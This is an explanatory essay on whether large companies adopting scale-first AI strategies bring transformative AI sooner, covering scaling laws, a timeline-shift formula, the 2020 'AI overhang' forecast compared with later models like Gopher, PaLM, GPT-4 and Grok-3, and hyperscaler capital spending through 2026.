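# Whether large institutions adopting scale-first strategies would shorten timelines to transformative AI

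## The question and the terms it needs

In May 2020 OpenAI, then a small research company, published GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text). It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training, which was ten times as many as any earlier model that uses all its parameters at once (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The computing for its training cost perhaps $5 million, according to an estimate Andy Jones repeated in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020). At the time, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and roughly as much again on capital investment.

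The gap between those sums raised a question that people who study AI have argued over since. If institutions of that size took up OpenAI's method and trained ever larger models, would AI that transforms society arrive sooner? Several, including Google and Meta, have now done so. The question is therefore partly historical (how much sooner, if at all, did their money bring today's systems?) and partly about the future, because other companies or governments could still join.

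### Transformative AI and how to date it

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Under its more detailed definition, a system would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off such a transition. A system would also qualify if it could do the work behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would count too if they became the main driver of the transition.

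Transformative AI is a looser idea than artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would still be transformative if it sped up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had found that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises a different objection, that it is far from obvious what it would take for advances in AI to cause a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". This vagueness makes it hard to measure a change in timelines, because nobody can say how many months earlier an event came if people would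 disagree about whether it had happened. Researchers mostly put dates on something measurable and assume that the arrival of transformative AI would shift with it. One such measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

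### Scaling laws and the scale-first strategy

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters until it predicts text with as little error as possible, and researchers call that error the loss. A scaling law is an equation that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such equations to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, if the developer divides the computation well between model size and data, loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is the computation that goes into training. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%, and another tenfold increase brings another 11%. They saw no sign of the trend bending, though they added that it must flatten somewhere before loss reaches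 zero. Later treatments, such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), write a floor into the equation:

L(C) = L∞ + k·C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and k and α are positive constants.

The argument for spending ten times as much to cut loss by 11% is that small cuts in loss can bring large gains in ability. The writer Gwern Branwen gave an example in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" and a model that always picks correctly differ by less than 0.02 bits of loss per character, yet any reader would notice the difference at once. GPT-3 lent the argument some support. Brown and colleagues found that it could take on new tasks from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no further training, and that larger models made better use of such examples. But a scaling law predicts only loss, not which abilities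 a given drop in loss will bring. Branwen wrote that he did not know which abilities a future GPT-4 would gain.

A scale-first strategy means seeking more capable AI mainly by applying more computation and data to known methods, rather than waiting for new ones. Branwen described OpenAI as betting on this strategy like a startup, without the funding or headcount of Google's laboratory DeepMind. In his reading, DeepMind expected to have to invent the parts of a mind one by one. An entrant is an institution that newly commits large sums to a scale-first strategy. The frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given date.

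### What laboratories do with computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. R&D compute also includes experiments, such as trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the laboratory never releases. It excludes the computation that serves customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they went public, it put the share at 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of operations is probably higher because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even so, an institution that copied OpenAI's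 R&D compute budget would spend most of it on experiments.

Experiments are how laboratories find better methods. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computation yield a more capable model, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from that progress. A new method that does the same job with half the operations doubles effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the pace of algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year and borrowed an equation from the economics of ideas to describe where it comes from:

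dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the multiplier that turns training compute into effective compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. More experiments mean faster improvement, but each further percentage gain takes more of them than the last. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The equation has no term for human researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the scarce input. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve AI software on existing chips.

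An overhang is a gap between what existing resources could already build and what anyone has built. Jones thought in 2020 that such a gap existed and that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger within months. Branwen attributed the gap to people's beliefs, since the hardware and budgets were already there. An overhang lets a rich institution act as soon as it decides to, rather than wait for somebody to build the chips and power supply.

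### How an entrant could change the date, or fail to

An entrant can bring transformative AI nearer most directly by training a larger model than anyone else would have trained. This now takes a great deal of money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The entrant can also fund experiments that lead to better methods, which seldom stay in one laboratory for long because ideas spread through publications and rumour.

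An entrant can speed up other laboratories. Competitors that fear falling behind may spend this year what they had planned to spend next year. Large orders also encourage suppliers to expand the supply of chips and electricity, and the added capacity remains after the orders are filled. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using only about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, so most of the compute added in the boom it started went to others.

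All of this can also have little effect, because the entrant may only catch up. Denain and Wu point out that if most R&D spending goes on finding out what works, a follower that learns the answers from the leaders can reproduce their results for a fraction of the cost. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this by extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. A company in that position adds a competitor but doesn't advance the frontier, unless the leaders respond to the threat by speeding up.

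Scarce chips are another obstacle. The hourly price of renting a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. While factories cannot produce more chips, each one an entrant buys leaves one fewer for others, so its spending mainly raises prices.

Fragmentation is the division of an industry's resources among more competing laboratories. Ten laboratories with a tenth of the chips each cannot train as large a model as one laboratory with all of them, and they will repeat many of each other's experiments. Fragmentation also affects researchers. When Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta in 2025, any who accepted gave up work elsewhere, and the effect on the frontier depends on whether they achieve more at Meta than they would have in their old jobs. The division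 of chips, at least, can be reversed if one company rents them to another. Elon Musk's xAI built a data centre called Colossus 1, with the computing power of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of it, along with part of a second one, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. xAI's construction may therefore have left the leading laboratories with more chips than they would otherwise have had.

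An entrant shortens the timeline if a given capability arrives earlier than it would have had the entrant stayed out. The timeline shift is the difference between those two dates. Fast progress after an entry does not establish a shift, because progress might have been just as fast anyway, with other investors supplying the money and other buyers taking the chips. For example, if another company would have released something like ChatGPT six months later, with the same effect on investors, then OpenAI's launch brought the boom forward by six months, however large the boom was.

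### The arithmetic of an earlier date

Suppose that the compute of the largest training runs grows g-fold every year, and that an entrant at one stroke makes it m times what it would have been, after which growth continues at the old rate. Without the entrant, a milestone at R times today's compute is ln(R)/ln(g) years away. With the entrant, growth has only a factor of R/m left to cover, which takes ln(R/m)/ln(g) years. The difference is the timeline shift:

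ln(m) / ln(g) years

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, a one-off tenfold increase saves ln(10)/ln(5) = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. A doubling saves about 5 months, and a hundredfold increase saves nearly three years. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, training compute rose roughly a hundredfold between numbered generations of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern. The formula no longer contains R, so the saving is the same for near and distant milestones. The saving is smaller if compute was already growing faster. An entrant whose largest run only equals the leader's has m = 1 and saves no time by this route, since ln(1) = 0.

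The answer changes if the milestone is an amount of effective compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold a year, so effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year. An entrant that only makes the final training run ten times larger then saves ln(10)/ln(17.5) = 0.80 years, a little under 10 months, rather than the 17 months the simple formula gives, because better methods would soon have provided part of the same increase. If the entrant also makes the frontier's experimental compute ten times larger, the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use implies that methods improve faster for a while too, and the saving returns to 17 months once that effect is complete.

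An entrant could instead raise the growth rate of compute. A 1,000-fold increase takes ln(1000)/ln(4) = 4.98 years at fourfold annual growth and 4.29 years at fivefold growth, so the faster rate saves about 8 months. In this case the saving depends on how large an increase is needed, and it doubles for a million-fold increase.

### Progress pulled forward and faster growth that lasts

These calculations assume that growth will continue at its current pace, which it probably cannot. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Once the leading laboratories have absorbed most of the world's AI chips, maintaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling that spending every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. OpenAI's projections, as Whitfill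 and colleagues plot them, show its compute growing more slowly from about 2028. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of R&D compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Progress would continue, since even flat spending keeps adding chips, and newer chips do more for the same price.

If there is a ceiling on spending, an entrant may only bring progress forward. Suppose the entrant causes the industry to reach the ceiling in 2029 instead of 2030. Capabilities that need less compute than the ceiling allows then arrive up to a year early. From 2030 on, the industry spends the same amount each year on chips of the same quality with or without the entrant, so a milestone that needs far more compute arrives at about the same date either way. The only remaining head start comes from the extra year of chips and experiments.

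A lasting rise in the growth rate, by contrast, saves more time the further away the milestone is. An entrant could cause one if its orders made chips improve faster year after year, or if its products earned enough to keep spending growing when it would otherwise have stalled.

Raising the spending ceiling once is a lesser change, though it could still matter more than anything an entrant does before the slowdown. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending stayed flat and training compute grew only at that rate, doubling compute would save ln(2)/ln(1.3) = 2.6 years, compared with six months when compute is growing fourfold a year. This overstates the difference for the first few years, when the stock of chips would still be building up. A government could raise the ceiling by spending more than private investors ever would, but a company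 could not do so just by spending in 2026 what its competitors would have spent in 2027.

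## The 2020 prediction of a scaling race, and what followed

Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, published *Are we in an AI overhang?* in July 2020, two months after GPT-3 came out. His forecast is unusually easy to check because he named the companies (Google, Facebook and others like them), the size of the projects (a hundred times GPT-3) and, loosely, the date (months away).

### The argument from budgets

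Jones added perhaps $10 million for labour to GPT-3's $5 million computing cost. He rounded the combined budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft to $100 billion a year, so even $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger would be 1% of that. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, whose product seemed much further from market. He thought executives only had to stop treating language models as blue-sky research and start asking how soon they could make a profit.

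Jones also thought the computing could be much cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumes Nvidia V100 chips that cost $10,000 each, perform 30 trillion operations a second and last a year, or about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day (10^15 operations a second for a day). A gaming card that cost $1,000 and performed 125 trillion operations a second implied a price of only $25. Jones doubted anyone could reach that price, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. But a tenfold saving would bring the cost of even a model 1,000 times GPT-3 down to about $1 billion.

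If such a model plainly outdid people at a wide range of paid work, he expected investment to keep growing until spending on the largest models reached a substantial share of world output. Governments might invest too, as the United States had in the Apollo programme. If the model fell short of that standard, he expected progress to slow to the pace at which chips improve.

### Why Google had not already done it

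One reader of the post asked why Google had not built an enormous language model if such models were worth building. The reader argued that Google's researchers weren't stupid and had invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 uses.

Gwern Branwen replied that OpenAI's rivals did not believe in scaling, and he expanded the reply in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He thought Google Brain, then Google's other AI laboratory alongside DeepMind, was too practical. It would build a very large model if it expected to use it in something like Google Translate. DeepMind had Google's money and could afford to build a mind part by part. Branwen argued that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at that, so it had little to lose by betting on scale. He wrote that rivals could copy GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

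His best evidence is a comparison with AlphaGo Zero, the program DeepMind used to master the board game Go in 2017. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and OpenAI estimates that AlphaGo Zero took 1,860. DeepMind had therefore already used about half as much computation on a game as GPT-3 required, so it is hard to believe that it couldn't afford a language model.

Jones and Branwen agreed that an overhang existed but disagreed about what would follow. Jones thought budgets would move once executives had seen GPT-3. Branwen thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. On 26 October 2020 he noted that nobody had yet produced a new dense model (one that uses all its parameters at once) with even 17 billion parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-3.

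### What the companies trained

DeepMind was then only weeks from training a model larger than GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained for 920 hours in November and December 2020 on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips. The paper reports training compute of 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the 3.14 × 10^23 that OpenAI reported for GPT-3. The like-for-like ratio is nearer 1.6, because DeepMind's figure includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders could not know that it had changed course.

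Google's models followed in early 2022. *LaMDA* (2022) reports 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP for training the chatbot model of that name, 13% more than GPT-3. According to *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), the 540-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and on 3,072 for another 336. That is 2.2 times Gopher's chip-hours, on faster chips, so PaLM probably used well over 10^24 FLOP. In May 2022 Meta (formerly Facebook) released OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts seven months from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's training and 23 months to OPT-175B's release.

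None of these came close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. The first model that did was OpenAI's own GPT-4, released in March 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3, with an estimated 67 times as much. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the first to pass 100 times, in December 2023.

| Model | Developer | Paper or release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
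| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 (trained by December 2020) | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2 |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 3.55 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | same budget as Gopher | about 2 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | over 10^24, inferred from chip-hours | over 4 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 |
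| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,500 |

The compute estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini are rough. Gemini's rests partly on its benchmark scores, and when Epoch AI tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. GPT-4 passed the hundredfold mark if its true compute was at least 1.5 times the estimate, and Gemini missed it if its estimate is at least 1.6 times too high. Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, is the first model above the mark whose estimate Epoch AI calls precise. A model therefore first passed the mark between March 2023 and July 2024. The best guess is December 2023, forty months after Jones wrote.

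Money was less of an obstacle than even Jones had assumed. Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* cites an estimate from the 2025 AI Index report that Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost $192 million to train at cloud rental prices. This is about a fifth of the $1 billion he had thought plausible for a hundredfold model, and works out to roughly $330 per petaflop/s-day, a third of the price he started from.

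### Jones's retraction and Branwen's second look

Nine months after the post, when a reader asked Jones about it, he called it "shrill" and said that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He now read "measured in months" as eighteen months at most, and still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase in that time but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely. When the eighteen months ended in January 2022, no model had reached even the tenfold increase.

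He explained that he had mistaken his own reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety, but he knew of nobody else who had, even among people he would have expected to react the same way. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had thought. He added that he was not unhappy about this.

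He reached this verdict without knowing about Gopher. DeepMind had responded to GPT-3 within months, or at least moved in the same direction, but Gopher was only slightly larger than GPT-3.

Branwen revised his view in the other direction. In May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he wrote that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s, that DeepMind and Google Brain were both prioritising scaling, and that researchers who had scoffed at GPT-3 now found its results too obvious to be interesting. He still described scaling as a minority view that many researchers in the field were extremely hostile to. He also expected the largest companies to be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. In a later note he called this his most important wrong prediction, because the success of ChatGPT was a "Sputnik moment" that drove them to do so. His 2020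 essay had asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, and in 2025 he added the answer that it roughly had.

### The obstacles Jones had listed

Jones had named seven things that might delay the projects, but he doubted that most of them would. One was that the scaling laws might fail. OpenAI's equations implied some kind of breakdown at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Branwen thought the evidence for that figure was very weak, and he was right not to worry, since GPT-4's estimated compute is about 240,000 petaflop/s-days. Another possible obstacle was that GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. DeepMind kept the same limit for Gopher and still improved on the best earlier results in about 81% of the tasks it could compare.

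The scaling laws did contain an error, but in a part that Jones had not examined. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from DeepMind, is about how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They found that the numbers of parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Developers had been enlarging their models while leaving the amount of text about the same. To test the finding, the team used as much compute as Gopher had taken to train a model a quarter of the size on over four times the data. This model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG across a large range of tasks.

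*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the error to how OpenAI fitted its scaling law in 2020. OpenAI used the early stages of many training runs rather than finished runs, which favoured large models trained for few steps. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter and Gopher on about one, while Chinchilla was trained on 20.

The survey also gives the usual approximation for training compute:

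C ≈ 6 · N · D

Jones had assumed that the number of training tokens would grow with the square root of compute, starting from GPT-3's 300 billion. A model trained with 100 times GPT-3's compute would then have 1.75 trillion parameters and be trained on 3 trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 510 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This better ratio requires 3.4 times as much text, but the model is 3.4 times smaller and therefore much easier to fit on the chips.

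This finding explains why the models companies built in 2020 and 2021 gained less from their compute than they could have. It came too late to explain why companies held back in those years, and the old scaling law, if anything, should have encouraged them to build very large models. The finding also made parameter counts a poor guide to the race, since a company could now multiply its compute with little or no increase in model size.

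Jones was right that a shortage of text would not stop anyone in these years. DeepMind chose to train Gopher on only 12.8% of the tokens it had already collected for the model.

Networking large numbers of chips took the companies effort. Jones had pictured a jump from 500 connected chips to 500,000, and wasn't sure whether the problem was serious. OpenAI was further along than he thought. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that GPT-3 was trained on 10,000 V100 chips. At DeepMind, Rae and colleagues had to fit 2.5 tebibytes of parameters and optimiser data (the optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the parameters) into chips with 16 gibibytes of memory per core. They spread the model over many chips and recalculated some values instead of storing them. Recalculation took 17% of the chips' time, and two methods of dividing the model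 among them took another 16%. This overhead was large, and such methods take time to develop, but it did not stop the project. Epoch AI's database *Compute-intensive models* lists 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for Grok-3.

The supply of chips mattered more. Jones estimated that the hardware for GPT-3 came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a few companies that each wanted a hundred times as much could exhaust the supply. Branwen described a persistent shortage in 2022, with five-year-old V100s still in heavy use. In its nine case studies of GPT-3-like models, Rethink Priorities found that limited access to compute hindered developers most, followed by limited machine learning and engineering expertise. But Google designs its own chips and had many of them, so the shortage cannot explain its slowness. Chip supply became a more general limit once spending rose sharply after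 2023.

Jones's last two candidates were profits and running costs. Since nobody can patent a trained model, competition might drive its price towards zero and discourage investment. Models of roughly GPT-3's scale did become common. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* lists 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, almost half of them with parameters that anyone can download. Companies still spent far more on the next generation. As for running costs, Jones had calculated that a model 1,000 times the scale of GPT-3 would cost $2 per page of output, which he considered cheap. Running costs did influence what companies built, however. Developers have since often trained models on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio calls for, which wastes some training compute but gives a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

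### Belief, organisation and the speed of change

That leaves Branwen's explanation, which the case studies support for the companies that mattered most to Jones's forecast. Rethink Priorities concluded that DeepMind and Google's own laboratories were held back by not realising how useful models like GPT-3 were, or how predictably the benefits grew with scale.

These companies' belief in scaling was a matter of degree, however. By late 2020 DeepMind believed in large language models enough to train one on 4,096 chips for more than five weeks, but not enough to attempt ten times the scale of GPT-3, let alone a hundred. Eighteen months after GPT-3, Google's GLaM model outscored it with 2.8 times less chip time. Google's researchers presented this saving as evidence that AI's energy use need not grow as fast as people feared, whereas a company convinced of the scaling hypothesis would have been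 tempted to use it to train an even larger model.

The companies' organisation slowed them further. Branwen thought that by 2022, decisions from the top had come to constrain Google Brain and DeepMind more than researchers' views did. Neither seemed able to turn its work into public products, and people kept leaving for startups that could. Facebook's laboratory puzzled him more. Facebook was buying plenty of hardware, but Mark Zuckerberg wanted it for the "metaverse", his plan for shared virtual worlds. The laboratory had just been reorganised, and its best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, openly scoffed at scaling. Branwen had the impression that it was adopting scaling grudgingly, because nothing else gave results worth publishing.

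Jones was right about the direction. He named Google and Facebook, and Google trained the first model to pass the hundredfold mark on the best estimates, while Facebook trained the first to pass it on a precise estimate. The thousandfold model, which he had treated as speculation, also arrived. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Jones's timing was off by about two years, even on the eighteen-month reading.

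He wrongly expected training compute to jump. It grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and about 4.7-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok-3. All three rates fall within Epoch AI's general estimate of four- to fivefold annual growth at the frontier. If companies had a large unused budget that no one had noticed, they spent it without pushing growth above its usual rate.

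The entrants may still have made a difference. Epoch AI's trend partly consists of their models, and somebody had to pay for each step, so the growth might have slowed without Google, Meta and xAI. But the record rules out the sudden version of the argument, in which one convincing demonstration leads rich companies to spend in a year what they would otherwise have spent over several.

This history also suggests that companies imitate a result much faster than they commit large sums to scaling it. DeepMind began training its answer to GPT-3 about six months after the paper came out. A laboratory can probably pay for a project of that size out of resources it already controls. A project costing hundreds of millions of dollars needs the agreement of people who run the whole company. At Google, getting that agreement took more than three years and, if Branwen is right about the "Sputnik moment",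 required the pressure of a competitor's hit product.

### Whether the forecast could recruit competitors

Some of Jones's first readers worried about the post's own effects. One commenter said that OpenAI cared more about the public good than a typical AI laboratory, and that the post amounted to a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with it. Another replied that executives didn't need an essay to wonder why a rival had something their company lacked, and that OpenAI had given them far better evidence by letting outsiders try GPT-3. Someone else doubted that having the thought would change much, since carmakers had known for fifteen years that the future was electric and most had barely moved.

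The post reached readers beyond LessWrong, where Jones had published it, through the technology site Slashdot and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A LessWrong moderator considered the risk before recommending it to more of the site's readers. He concluded that many people in machine learning already held the view, that the argument was public anyway, and that open discussion would help people who cared about safety to coordinate.

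The timing suggests that the post did little to persuade DeepMind to scale up. Gopher began training less than four months after the post appeared, and by then DeepMind had assembled 10.5 terabytes of text and the software to train on thousands of chips. OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-3 is a much more likely influence. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that sped up similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software tools. Branwen had made a similar point in 2020 by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the one secret of the atomic bomb that might have been worth keeping was that it could be built.

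## The investment record: spending, chips and power

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft made roughly $175 billion of capital investments in a single quarter, July to September 2026. Jones had rounded their combined yearly budgets to $100 billion. Whether this spending brought transformative AI nearer depends first on whether it bought more computation or only more expensive chips.

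### Capital spending and the plans for 2027

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as land, buildings and servers. No single source covers Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for the whole period, so the table combines several. The 2015 and 2020 figures come from Voronoi. The 2022 figure is the total in Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, minus Oracle's share. The 2025 figure comes from Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026). The rest come from Fitzgerald, and the 2024 total is calculated from his statement that the latest quarter equalled 84% of it.

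| Period | Combined capital spending of the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $24 billion |
| 2020 | $94 billion |
| 2022 | about $151 billion |
| 2024 | about $250 billion |
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| January to September 2026 | over $515 billion |
| 2026, companies' October guidance | $720–740 billion |

The counts differ in whether they include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Bloomberg's total for 2025, which Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) quotes, is only $359 billion. To get round the problem, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* went back to the companies' financial filings and added up cash spending and new leases in the same way for each. It found growth of 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, for these four companies and Oracle together. (Hyperscalers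 are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.)

The companies have not yet given dollar figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than its 2026 figure of $220 billion, and Alphabet expects a significant increase on its $195–205 billion. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers goes as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

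### Customers, experiments and training runs

Much of this money has little to do with AI research. Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on AWS, its cloud business, and the rest on other parts of the company. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its own cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of the total. *Over $700 Billion for 2026* notes that Meta doesn't sell cloud capacity, but outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that about half of its AI computing ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users.

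Cloud spending still pays for some research, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's lab together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024.

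If the other four laboratories divide their compute as OpenAI does, frontier R&D takes less than a quarter of the world's AI compute. Denain and Wu put the final training runs of released models at about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024. At that rate, these runs would use 2% or 3% of the world total. This calculation is rough because it applies one company's spending split to all five laboratories and combines figures from two different years. Still, it means that a company can build an enormous data centre without adding anything to frontier research. A laboratory can also make its largest training run several times bigger without a new data centre by taking chips away from customers or experiments.

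### From dollars to chips

The spending bought more computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that chip spending grew about 68% a year, almost the same as the 70% growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending. Larger budgets therefore account for somewhat more than half of the growth in computing power, and better chips for the rest.

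Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster still, increasing fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four- to sixfold). Developers achieved this partly by training for longer, and the leading laboratories have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

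The largest individual machines have also grown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 newer chips, cost about $7 billion and had over 50 times Summit's performance. The performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year.

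The pace has since picked up a little. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each had the largest site at some point. In November 2026 the largest known site was xAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 7.5 times what the first Colossus had in February 2025.

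Private companies paid for most of this growth. In Pilz and colleagues' data, industry's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. Governments' leading systems also grew, by a factor of 1.9 a year, but companies' leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about eight over six years. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is representative.

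### Why the largest training run can fall behind

In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is only slightly more than the estimate for Grok 3, released in February 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 3, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, roughly eight times the Grok 4 figure. Laboratories now seldom publish their training compute, so a larger model may exist that outsiders don't know about. But the gap is wide, and it opened while capital spending was rising by more than half every year.

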